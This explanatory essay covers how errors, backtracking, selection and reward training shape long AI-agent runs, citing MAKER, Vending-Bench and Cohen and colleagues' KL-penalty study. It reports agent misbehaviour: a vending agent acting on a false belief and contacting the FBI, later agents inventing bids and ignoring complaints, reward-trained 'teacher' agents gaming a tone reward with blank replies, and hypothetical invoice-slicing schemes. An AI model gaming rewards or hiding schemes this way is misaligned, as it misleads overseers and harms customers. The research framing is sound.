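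The third premise, that errors are never repaired, affects the result most. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs 99% of those errors, only one step in 10,000 goes wrong for good, and 1,000 steps succeed with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. Reasoning models often repair their work by writing "wait" and redoing a line. But an agent can't repair errors it doesn't notice, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

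*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) starts from assumptions similar to LeCun's but draws a more hopeful conclusion. If each step succeeds with probability p, a model completes half its tasks when they are ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps long. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Each improvement looks tiny when measured on single steps, but it makes the feasible task about ten times longer.

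### When a model reads its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested the assumptions. To measure how well models carry out a plan, they removed the need to make one. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time, but their accuracy fell as the runs went on. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered directly, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

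To find out why, the researchers edited each model's history so that a chosen share of its earlier answers was wrong. They scored a later turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were nearly perfect after a history without errors, but also got worse after one with errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning.

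We would expect a good imitator to make more errors after it has already made some. A record full of wrong sums looks like the work of someone who can't add, so the most likely continuation is another wrong sum, just as a record of careful work makes more careful work likely. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task with practice. An imitator that continues its own record in the most plausible way could thus drift away from how a person would do the job.

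Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had made them aim for the right answer more than for a plausible continuation, or because they worked out each turn afresh, since their earlier reasoning was no longer in view and they didn't refer back to earlier answers. Cutting old turns from the history also helped models that answered without reasoning first, but this is safe only when the latest total contains all the information that matters. Telling models to recheck their work had mixed results. Rechecking used up the space for text, and some models made new arithmetic errors while looking for old ones.

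The researchers then measured how many additions a model could do in one turn and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent and never corrected, this would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. These are 2025 models, and adding numbers is much simpler than running an office. Sinha and colleagues also read published logs of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests, and judged that between 20% and 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning. However, they read the logs by hand and admit that it is often debatable whether a given step was right.

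*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the view that many failures on long tasks are failures of execution. Models had to list the first moves of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt gave the method, and the researchers labelled the disks in random order so that models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell with length as it would if small random errors were adding up, with no sign of a sudden collapse in reasoning.

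*LEAD* (2026), which is about the "no-recovery bottleneck" in its title, uses the same puzzle and one about swapping rows of coloured pieces. One of its baseline methods runs each step in a separate call, where the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the new position. This prevents earlier errors in the text from making new ones more likely. However, if the returned position is wrong, the next call starts from it and has nothing to check it against.

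### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) kept errors from adding up by checking each step before going on to the next. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they used a system called MAKER to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeated the call for each step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because long answers were wrong about a tenth of the time.

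If a single call is right with probability p and the wrong answers all agree with one another, which is the worst case, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If the model makes one error in 1,000 calls, roughly the rate for short responses, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a billion steps. The chance of getting the entire puzzle right is then about 0.999, compared with less than 10⁻⁴⁵⁵ with one call per step. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

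The system completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does no long reasoning. This shows that small errors per step need not ruin a long run. But voting is reliable only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one at each step. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a step, more votes make that mistake more likely to win. In a test on 10,000 random steps, Meyerson and colleagues found none that two independent runs both got wrong. During the full puzzle, however, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting.

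Majority voting helped Sinha and colleagues much less, improving their running totals only marginally. A likely reason is that all the votes came from a model given the same long history, so they would tend to be wrong at the same time.

The puzzle also has a known solution, which the researchers put in every prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution from insight (the invention of ideas and plans) and say that their experiment covers only execution. The strategy they supplied was ordinary. It appears in textbooks, and models suggest it more often than any other when the prompt doesn't include one.

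### Losing the thread

Running a business doesn't have a correct next move at every step, and an agent can't determine by voting whether a delivery has arrived. *Vending-Bench* gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. An agent could send up to 2,000 messages. It could see its last 30,000 tokens and keep longer notes in databases. Each model had five runs.

| | Mean final net worth | Worst run |
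|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,217.93 | $476.00 |
| o3-mini | $906.86 | $369.05 |
| One human, one attempt | $844.05 | $844.05 |
| GPT-4o | $335.46 | $265.65 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human on average, but in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent mistook an order for a delivery, couldn't stock the machine, and searched for a support team that didn't exist. It then announced that the business was closing, and when the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Each message follows from the previous one if we accept that the business had closed, but the agent never went back to check its original mistake.

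Breakdowns didn't clearly coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so forgetting alone doesn't explain them. The human comparison is weak because it is based on one person who played for five hours.

*AutoVend* (2026) lists several similar tests, which cover online shops and a supermarket, and notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. TechRepublic reported a mean balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in the later, year-long test. This isn't directly comparable with the 2025 figures, and an average can hide a bad run, but an agent that earns this much over a year against rivals must usually recover from its mistakes. Better recovery had made the business profitable, but the agent's conduct was still unusual, since it invented bids and ignored complaints.

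### Correcting towards practice or towards a goal

To correct a mistake, an agent or a supervisor needs something to compare it with. DAgger compares the imitator's action with what the demonstrator would have done. A check on a running total compares the total with the right answer, and a check on a business plan usually compares the plan with the goal.

Suppose the agent that splits invoices issues one for 5,100 to a customer whose limit is 5,000. A checker who cares only about fast payment will reduce it to 4,900 and move the rest to another invoice. An experienced clerk reviewing the same file will ask why one order has four invoices, and will merge them. Both correct an error, but the first correction makes the plan work better while leaving it as strange as before, and the second brings it back to normal office practice.

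In a simple model, each step of an agent's run moves it one unit up or down at random on a scale of distance from ordinary practice. Without correction, the run is typically about 32 units from where it started after 1,000 steps. If each step also removes a tenth of the distance to ordinary practice, the run usually stays within two or three units of it, however long the run lasts. If each step instead removes a tenth of the distance to a goal 100 units away, the run is just as steady, but it settles about 100 units from ordinary practice.

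Correction towards a goal can even make strange plans more common, because it lets agents finish them. Suppose the invoice agent has a 1% chance of a serious slip with each of its 600 customers, and any such slip would expose the scheme. The probability that it gets through all 600 customers without a slip is 0.0024. If it catches and repairs 99% of those slips before they expose the scheme, its probability of success rises to 0.94. Agents that make many mistakes can't carry out long plans of any kind, including those a supervisor would object to.

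The two kinds of correction often agree, since ordinary practice is often the best way to reach a goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, only the standard strategy meets the goal. But staying close to ordinary practice isn't always desirable. A colleague who insisted on the usual procedure would block the clerk's idea of using a parcel's weight to count its units.

Correcting towards practice also works only if the comparison covers enough of the plan. Someone who looks only at the latest download and asks whether a clerk with 399 supplier guides would fetch another will probably say yes. To correct the agent, they would need to ask whether a clerk would have collected 399 guides in the first place.

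Removing errors also makes a run less human. At one move a second, MAKER's puzzle would take a person 12 days without sleep, and nobody would finish it without a slip. People do complete very long jobs, but their records contain crossings-out, credit notes and apologies. A flawless log of a million actions is therefore atypical, even if the plan comes from a textbook. Readers can take such a log as good evidence that a machine did the work, but they can learn little from it about whether the plan was odd.

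### Pooling what people do

Ordinary human choices can also correct one another. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to play chess purely by imitating game transcripts, and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They traced this to low-temperature sampling. Sampling at temperature τ means raising each move's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to 1, so a lower temperature favours likely moves more strongly.

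Suppose that in some position 70% of players find the good move, and the rest are split equally among three different blunders. An exact imitator blunders 30% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, and the good move's share rises to 0.49/0.52, or about 94%. Blunders fall to about 6% without anyone telling the model which move is good, because only 10% of players make each blunder.

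If the same percentages held independently at each of a game's 40 moves, a player from the data would find all 40 good moves in about one game in 1.6 million, and the model would do so in about one in 11. Each of the model's moves is the one people most often play, and any player would understand it, but hardly any could play a whole game that way. Pooling has kept the moves close to how people play but removed the lapses that are also part of human play.

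This depends on people making different mistakes. If 70% of players fell for a trap, the same low temperature would make the model fall for it 94% of the time. In collecting late payments, a low temperature would help little if most clerks shared a bad habit, such as never checking whether the customer had received the goods. Low temperatures are also risky in open-ended writing, where always choosing the likeliest token made GPT-2 repeat itself in loops. Zhang and colleagues' experiment used chess, where the rules determine who has won.

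## How backtracking changes which plans survive

An agent whose plan isn't working can return to an earlier point and try another branch instead of just repairing its last step. Computer scientists call this backtracking. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), a paper on training a reasoning model, distinguishes it from verification by counting a step as backtracking only if it reverses course. A clerk who adds up an invoice again and gets the same total has verified it but hasn't changed her plan.

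### The search and what remains of it

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, studied backtracking with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. In one of their sample searches, the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44, and the target is 18. The search tries 31 operations, but only three of them make up the solution, 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The trajectory includes all 31 operations, and the kept path is the three that remain when the abandoned attempts are removed.

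The invoice agent's reasoning could follow the same pattern. It considers sending reminders, but customers ignored the last ones. It then considers phoning, but drops that idea too because the customers' approval procedures are causing the delay. Finally, it thinks of smaller invoices. A person might have these thoughts in this order, and a manager who read them would probably find them sensible. But the agent carries out only the last idea, which survived because it passed the agent's test of bringing the money in quickly.

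Gandhi and colleagues point out that the text used to train language models mostly records what people decided, not how they decided it. Reasoning models write out both the process and the outcome. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that the models' reasoning often branches and returns to earlier steps, while their final answers are linear and polished. According to *ReasoningFlow* (2026), it is debatable whether such reasoning is meant to resemble human thought.

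### Ten unlikely choices in a row

Suppose an agent drafts plans with certain probabilities and keeps the first one that passes a test. The probability that it keeps a particular plan is

P(plan | kept) = P(plan) · P(pass | plan) / Σ P(any plan) · P(pass | that plan)

where the sum covers all the plans the agent could draft. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use the same rule, with a score in place of the chance of passing, to describe what developers want when they steer a language model with a test. Selection can change the mix of plans a great deal. If 99 drafts in 100 are reminders, which pass 1% of the time, and one in 100 slices the invoices and always passes, slicing makes up about half of the plans the agent keeps.

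The effect is larger when a plan needs several unusual choices. Suppose a plan works only if it takes the right branch at each of ten decisions, and people take that branch one time in four. Someone who works straight through has a 0.25¹⁰ chance of finding it, or one in 1,048,576. An agent that chooses branches at the same rate, completes each plan before testing it and starts again after every failure therefore needs 1,048,576 attempts on average, each ten steps long.

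Now give the agent a perfect check after every decision. When it takes a wrong branch, it goes back one step and tries again. Each decision takes four tries on average, so the whole plan takes about 40. Less frequent checks fall in between:

| When the agent checks | Average number of steps tried |
|---|---|
| After every decision | 40 |
| After every two decisions | 160 |
| After every five decisions | 10,240 |
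| Only at the end | 10,485,760 |

The agent keeps the same plan in all four cases, and only the amount of computation changes. People take each accepted step a quarter of the time, so no single step would look odd to a reviewer. But people would take the whole path only about once in a million times, because the ratios multiply across steps, as they do when an agent repeats a mild preference. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the computation saved by checking each step can grow exponentially with a plan's length.

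The one-in-a-million chance applies to a person who never goes back, but people do go back. A patient clerk with the same check would also need about 40 tries. She would finish about one time in 240 if she gave up after three failed tries at any one decision, and more than half the time if she allowed herself ten. Whether the kept path is atypical therefore depends on how long people usually persist and how easily they can tell a good branch from a bad one. An agent that can test a branch in a second at almost no cost will reach plans that people with the same ideas and standards would give up on.

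### A checker that is slightly wrong

Checking an unfinished plan perfectly requires knowing the probability that the plan will pass the final test if the work continues as usual. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing this probability is usually infeasible, so developers often train a checker on samples of how similar unfinished work turned out, and that checker makes mistakes.

Suppose the checker in the ten-decision example approves every right branch but also one in ten wrong branches. About 77% of the steps it accepts are right, but only 7% of finished plans are right at every step. If the checker approves only one in 100 wrong branches, 74% of finished plans are right at every step, but this falls to 5% for plans with 100 decisions.

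Even the worse of these checkers is very useful alongside a reliable test of the finished plan. An agent that uses the checker at every step, and starts again whenever the final test fails, needs to try about 420 steps on average, compared with 10.5 million without the checker.

Some errors are harder to notice because every finished plan still passes. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a string is acceptable if it contains no c. Half of the letters in acceptable strings should then be a. But if the checker's score is 10% too high whenever a string has just gained an a, that share rises to 52.4%. In a string of 100 letters, the surplus is hard to distinguish from chance, with a total variation distance of about 0.19 from the correct mix. In 10,000 letters, the distance is about 0.98 and the surplus is obvious.

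Suppose a stands for splitting an invoice, b for correcting it, and c for making an outright mistake. An agent with this checker would split somewhat too many invoices, and no test for mistakes would reveal that, because every week's work would pass.

The checker's score can also come too late. In another of their examples, a model writes 0s and 1s at random, and strings with more 1s score higher, so correct selection would give 1s about 73% of the time. If the score lags by one step, it is the same whichever digit the model writes next, so choosing step by step gives 1s only half the time, as if there were no checker. The late score shows whether the previous digit was a good choice, but only an agent that can go back can use that information. Office agents are often in this position, since a customer's reply may arrive after the next invoice has gone out.

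Another weakness of real checkers is that their developers mostly trained them on polished answers. Zou and colleagues asked four checkers to pick 1,000 examples each from 59,000 pieces of model reasoning, then trained a smaller model on each selection. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model solved 68.4% after training on a random selection, between 67.8% and 77.0% after training on the checkers' selections, and 78.8% after training on a selection made by people. The best checker did slightly better when it scored only the final answers. A checker that judges finished work well may therefore be poor at choosing which unfinished branch to keep.

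### Going back at random

Rohatgi and colleagues propose VGB, a method that sometimes backtracks even from a branch that the checker scores highly. It treats all possible outputs as a tree, where each position is a partial output and each branch adds a step. At every turn, VGB stays where it is with probability one half. Otherwise it moves forward to a possible continuation or back one step, with each move chosen at random in proportion to its weight. The weight of a continuation is the model's probability for it multiplied by the checker's score for the result. The weight of going back is the checker's score for the current position.

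If the checker is perfect, the weights of all the continuations add up to the score of the current position, so VGB goes back as often as it goes forward. If the checker has overrated the current position, the weights will add up to less than that score, and VGB becomes more likely to go back. This lets VGB use information that arrives only after it has taken a step.

In the long run, the weights also make VGB travel along each branch equally often in both directions. A finished output is connected to the tree only by its last step, so the checker's scores for unfinished outputs cancel out, and how often VGB visits a finished output depends only on the model's probability for it and its result on the final test. If the final test is exact and the walk is long enough, the finished outputs follow the selection formula regardless of the checker's errors on unfinished outputs.

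The time backtracking takes depends on the size of the checker's errors. If the checker's scores are always within a fixed factor of the true values, the time grows roughly with the cube of the output's length, or with its square after a refinement. Repeated blind restarts can take exponentially long. Without an exact final test, the guarantee is weaker. It mainly ensures that most of the outputs a correct selection would produce don't become far too rare.

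In one experiment, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small language model, had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter "e". The standard method blocks every token that contains an "e" and never goes back, so it can begin a phrase that has no natural ending without an "e". A language model acting as judge found the sentences from VGB, which can backtrack, more coherent across a broad range of settings. When the task was to write tests for a Python function, VGB came closer than step-by-step selection to the right mix of lengths, but the two methods did not clearly differ in the types of test they produced or in their variety.

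These experiments used small models and short outputs, and the improvements mostly required more computation. To save time, the researchers stopped each walk at its first finished output, which the theory doesn't cover. The theory is reassuring only if the final test is good. VGB removes a checker's accidental bias towards splitting invoices, but if the final test measures how fast the money arrives, VGB will also more reliably find plans that split them.

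### Teaching a model to search

A model can also search within its own text, without software that moves it back and forth. To test whether a model can learn this, Gandhi and colleagues trained two small models from scratch on 500,000 Countdown problems. They trained one on only an efficient solution to each problem, and the other on complete searches by 12 simple programs, including the dead ends. Only 57% of these searches reached the target. On problems with new sets of numbers, the model trained on searches solved 51.27%, compared with 25.73% for the model trained on solutions.

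They then trained the searching model further to produce correct results. It solved about 36% of a set of problems that the programs had failed to solve in the training data, and about 4% of those that none of the 12 programs could solve. The study dates from 2024 and its model was tiny by current standards, but it remains a clear example of a model finding solutions that none of its teachers could find. Because those teachers were programs, the study also shows that backtracking need not resemble human trial and error.

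Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, returned to Countdown to find out why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After training, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. The researchers looked for four habits they also associate with expert human problem solvers: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama.

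To test whether the habits caused the difference, the researchers first trained Llama briefly on worked examples that showed them. With examples that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen had. Examples that showed the right habits but reached wrong answers worked just as well. When the examples contained empty or filler text instead of reasoning, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer answers alone didn't help.

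Llama had evidently learned a way of searching rather than particular solutions. Each of its moves is recognisable, since people also write "this approach won't work because" and start again. But backtracking was infrequent even in the mathematical web pages the researchers sampled, presumably because people leave abandoned attempts out of what they publish. Qwen's reasoning also became less like a person thinking aloud as training continued. Early on it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

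### Selecting for likelihood

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses a model's own probabilities as the test. Its method, power sampling, aims to raise the probability of each complete output to a power, such as 4, and rescale the results to add up to 1. With a power of 4, an output that was ten times as likely as another becomes 10,000 times as likely. In the selection formula, this means each draft passes with a chance proportional to the cube of its probability.

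This sounds like sampling at a low temperature, which helped the chess model play better than its teachers, but a low temperature sharpens the choice of each token separately. Karan and Du show the difference with outputs of only two tokens. The model gives "ab" a probability of 0.40, "ba" and "bb" 0.25 each, and "aa" zero. (These add up to 0.90, but rescaling them doesn't affect the comparison.) Squaring the probabilities in the two ways gives:

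| | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probabilities, rescaled | 44.4% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Sharpening each token | 39.0% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Sharpening whole outputs | 56.1% | 21.9% | 21.9% |

The first token is more often "b" than "a", so sharpening each token favours "b", even though "b" leads to two less likely outputs. This makes the most likely output less likely than before. Sharpening whole outputs takes into account how likely the outputs that follow each first token are.

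Computing the sharpened distribution exactly is infeasible, so power sampling approximates it by backtracking. It repeatedly picks a random earlier point in the text, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version depending on how likely the two versions are. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% of the problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at a low temperature and 74.8% with power sampling. After reinforcement learning on similar problems, it solved 78.5%. Power sampling needed no further training or outside checker, but it generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

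A test based on likelihood works against plans that have a low probability in every wording, but it doesn't always keep an agent close to common practice. The test scores exact texts, and people can word the same plan in many ways. Suppose that outputs beginning with "a" carry out one plan and those beginning with "b" carry out another, and that plan a has one wording and plan b has several. The model produces plan b about 56% of the time, but after sharpening whole outputs it produces plan a about 56% of the time, because plan b's probability is split among its wordings.

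In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the sharpened distribution differs from the model's own mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain. Backtracking to random points therefore wastes effort, so their version backtracks mainly to the uncertain ones. This fits the earlier finding that a few sentences shape most of a chain of thought. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a later refinement, repeats the warning that sharpening complete responses differs fundamentally from lowering the temperature at each token.

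### What backtracking can't do

Backtracking can also make plans more ordinary if the reviewer favors steps that resemble human work. In the ten-decision example, suppose the reviewer always accepts the common branches and accepts the unusual one a third of the time, with no other test. The unusual branch's share of accepted steps falls from 25% to 10%, and the chance of taking it ten times in a row falls from one in a million to one in ten billion.

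But this works only if some ordinary plan also passes the agent's other tests. If the company insists on payment within a week and only sliced invoices achieve that, a reviewer who dislikes slicing but doesn't rule it out only slows the agent down. Under the selection formula, the one plan that can pass gets all the probability, however low its chance of passing.

Selection also cannot produce a plan that the model never proposes, and it is impractical when the model proposes the plan very rarely. If one of the ten decisions needed a branch that the model proposes once in a billion tries, the agent would need about a billion tries at that decision, even with a perfect check after every step. Karan and Du's results are consistent with this limit. When they gave each method many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, ordinary sampling eventually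 caught up with power sampling. Selection had mostly made it easier to reach solutions that the model could already produce.

That range can change during a run, because a model's proposals depend on what has already happened. Once reminders and phone calls have failed, an agent, like a person, is more likely to suggest smaller invoices. The last step may therefore be typical given the whole trajectory, and look strange only to someone who sees the kept path without the failures that led to it.

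Much backtracking also achieves nothing. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, interrupted reasoning models at various points in hard competition problems and inserted the correct solution as if the model had just written it. The models often questioned or discarded the solution and went on reasoning at length, sometimes to a wrong answer. One model accepted the right answer only after nearly 3,000 more tokens, giving lack of time as a reason. The study is small, covers one mathematics test, and uses older models. The sudden insertion may also have affected how the models responded. Still, a model that can't recognise a good branch may abandon it, however much it backtracks.

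An agent acting in the outside world can rarely return to exactly where it was. If it phones 50 customers about their bills and then abandons that plan, the path it keeps contains no phone calls, even though the customers received them.

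## What training on results does to the steps and to the whole

An agent that finds a plan by backtracking has to find it again on the next job. Training on results removes that need by storing what worked in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. The model attempts many tasks, a program checks each result, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. An invoice agent trained this way might start by slicing invoices, without first considering reminders or phone calls, and its log would no longer contain the failed ideas that made the choice understandable.

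### Rewarding whole runs

*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes GRPO, a common training method. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

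Every token in an answer gets the same score, whether or not it made any difference. The score also doesn't depend on whether a person would have written the token.

GRPO therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the model must pay for making answers likely that the reference considered unlikely. Training tries to maximise

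average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where β is the price of each nat of divergence. The best solution is

Q(run) = P(run) · exp(r(run)/β) / Z

where P is the base model's probability for a run, r is the run's reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the selection formula for backtracking, with exp(r/β) in place of the chance of passing the test.

Suppose the base model writes the slicing plan in one run out of 1,000, and only that plan earns the reward. At a β of 0.5, training makes successful runs about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others, so the plan's share rises only to 0.7%. At a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the share rises to 96%. As in the earlier example of one clerk in 1,000, a model that always uses the plan diverges from the base model by 6.9 nats, so the reward exceeds the divergence penalty once β is below about 0.14.

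### What an imitator can't rule out

Developers who use this penalty hope that a model close to the base model will also be close to the people the base model learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this can fail even if the base model is an extremely careful imitator. They worried that when rewards differ slightly from what the designers want, the behaviour that scores highest may be behaviour the designers would hate.

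The first problem is that KL divergence depends on the direction of the comparison. Training a base model makes it give reasonable probability to whatever people do, but it can still give a little probability to things people never do. Suppose no clerk would ever shred a customer's complaint, but the base model gives shredding a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that shreds one complaint in 1,000 has not moved away from the base model, but its divergence from the clerks is infinite.

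It makes sense for an imitator to leave some probability on such actions, because the clerks' records show only what they did in the situations that came up. The records don't contain enough information to exclude everything the clerks would refuse to do in a new situation. If the imitator gave an action zero probability and a clerk then took it, the usual measure of prediction error would be infinite.

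Cohen and colleagues made this precise with an idealised learner called Solomonoff induction. It considers every explanation of its data that a computer program can express, and halves the initial weight of each for every additional bit of program. One explanation of the clerks' records is an accurate model of a clerk. Another is a twin that behaves exactly like the clerk until a customer first pays in Icelandic krónur, and from then on does whatever brings in the most money. As long as nobody has paid in krónur, both predict the records equally well, so the twin's only disadvantage is its extra code. If that code took 20 bits, the twin would keep about a millionth of the clerk model's weight.

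An agent that seeks reward can wait for the first payment in krónur and then act as the twin would. This adds at most about 14 nats of KL divergence from the imitator, however long the agent continues. Most of the divergence comes from the first few actions. Those actions also increase the twin's weight in the imitator, so it predicts the later actions well and they add almost no divergence.

The researchers' first theorem generalises this to any goal and any kind of event that has not happened before. Once such an event happens, some way of acting comes as close as you like to the best achievable score while its total divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the goal, the event, and a number that combines the target score with the probability of the history so far, plus a small constant for the code that searches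 for good actions. It doesn't depend on how long the agent acts or how well the people in the records behaved.

More data helps only by making simple new events rarer. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest unprecedented event of your last month with that of your second month of life. However, they proved that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The budget developers can safely allow therefore hardly grows with more data.

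The theorem shows only that such behaviour exists. A very tight budget would still exclude it, and a weak agent might never find it. But a different measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the reference copied people perfectly, a limit on total variation would let an agent take an action no person would ever take, as long as it did so rarely. A KL limit at least rules out anything the reference gives a probability of exactly zero.

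### A teacher who stops talking

The researchers tested whether real models have this weakness with a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, a base language model, wrote the student's lines. The agent wrote the teacher's lines and received a score between 0 and 1 for each student reply, depending on how positive another program rated its tone. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference for the teacher's lines.

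The usual fixed penalty per unit of KL divergence didn't work. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a higher penalty the agent never started learning. The researchers therefore built an agent that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned too little.

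The agents with 20 nats were rewarded for happy students, but they learned to write nothing rather than to encourage the student. If the student also wrote nothing, the reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. These agents also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. They used most of their nats early, since a transcript full of empty turns makes another empty turn likely. Ten nats were too few for an agent to switch spacing or guarantee silence, but the agents with that limit used almost all of them to move toward this behavior, with moderate success.

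GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and judged the untrained model a better teacher than the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time, and a more complex or unpredictable one 96.0% of the time. Late in a conversation full of blank replies, each one is typical given those before it, but a teacher who repeatedly answers "I didn't want to bother you" with a blank line is very strange.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in about one of every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who behaves like this. They infer that the agents probably diverged from people by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the base model, which imitates people. This is a reasonable guess, but they didn't count real transcripts. Some web pages contain badly copied dialogues with missing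 lines, so Mixtral's probabilities may have been accurate for web text and wrong only for how real teachers behave.

When conversations were longer but the total divergence budget stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20 nats, even though the average divergence per token was smaller. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch. The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total divergence instead of divergence per token.

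### A stricter reference

The proposed remedy is to use Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which asks for help, as the reference. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns, so if one of those models is accurate, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is then also within 10 nats of the demonstrator and can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

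The drawbacks are that the agent must sometimes stop and ask, and that it may give up some of the benefits of superhuman ability. No one has a practical way to build the imitator yet. Combining several models might approximate it, but the researchers are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

They also acknowledge the limits of their warning. No real system performs Solomonoff induction, and their language model and training were too weak to test the theorem directly. Silence was a simple strategy that scored well, but the experiment doesn't show that the best strategies are generally simple, which the theory requires. It does support the claim that training for reward can lead a model to adopt simple behaviour to which an imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability.

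Nobody appears to have built a practical version of the remedy since, and some developers have removed the penalty. DAPO, a leading variant of GRPO, has no KL term, so its objective doesn't penalize the model's total distance from the base model, although a separate rule limits how much each update can change the model.

### A few changed tokens

Even without a penalty, training leaves most of a model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one using DAPO and the other using a more conservative recipe called SimpleRL. The team had the trained models answer competition mathematics problems and measured how far their probabilities at each token differed from the base model's. The difference was close to zero at more than 83% of tokens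 for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL.

They then swapped tokens between the models. In one setup, the base model wrote the answer, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. The other setup reversed the roles. The table gives the results for the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
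|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with SimpleRL tokens | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL model with base tokens | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base model with DAPO tokens | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO model with base tokens | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

A small share of tokens accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so no single token was decisive. Most of the base model's tokens that ruined the trained model's answers were plausible, and a reader would often have considered them interchangeable with the trained model's tokens. A reviewer reading token by token could hardly have picked out the ones that mattered, and the researchers could do so only by running both models at every point.

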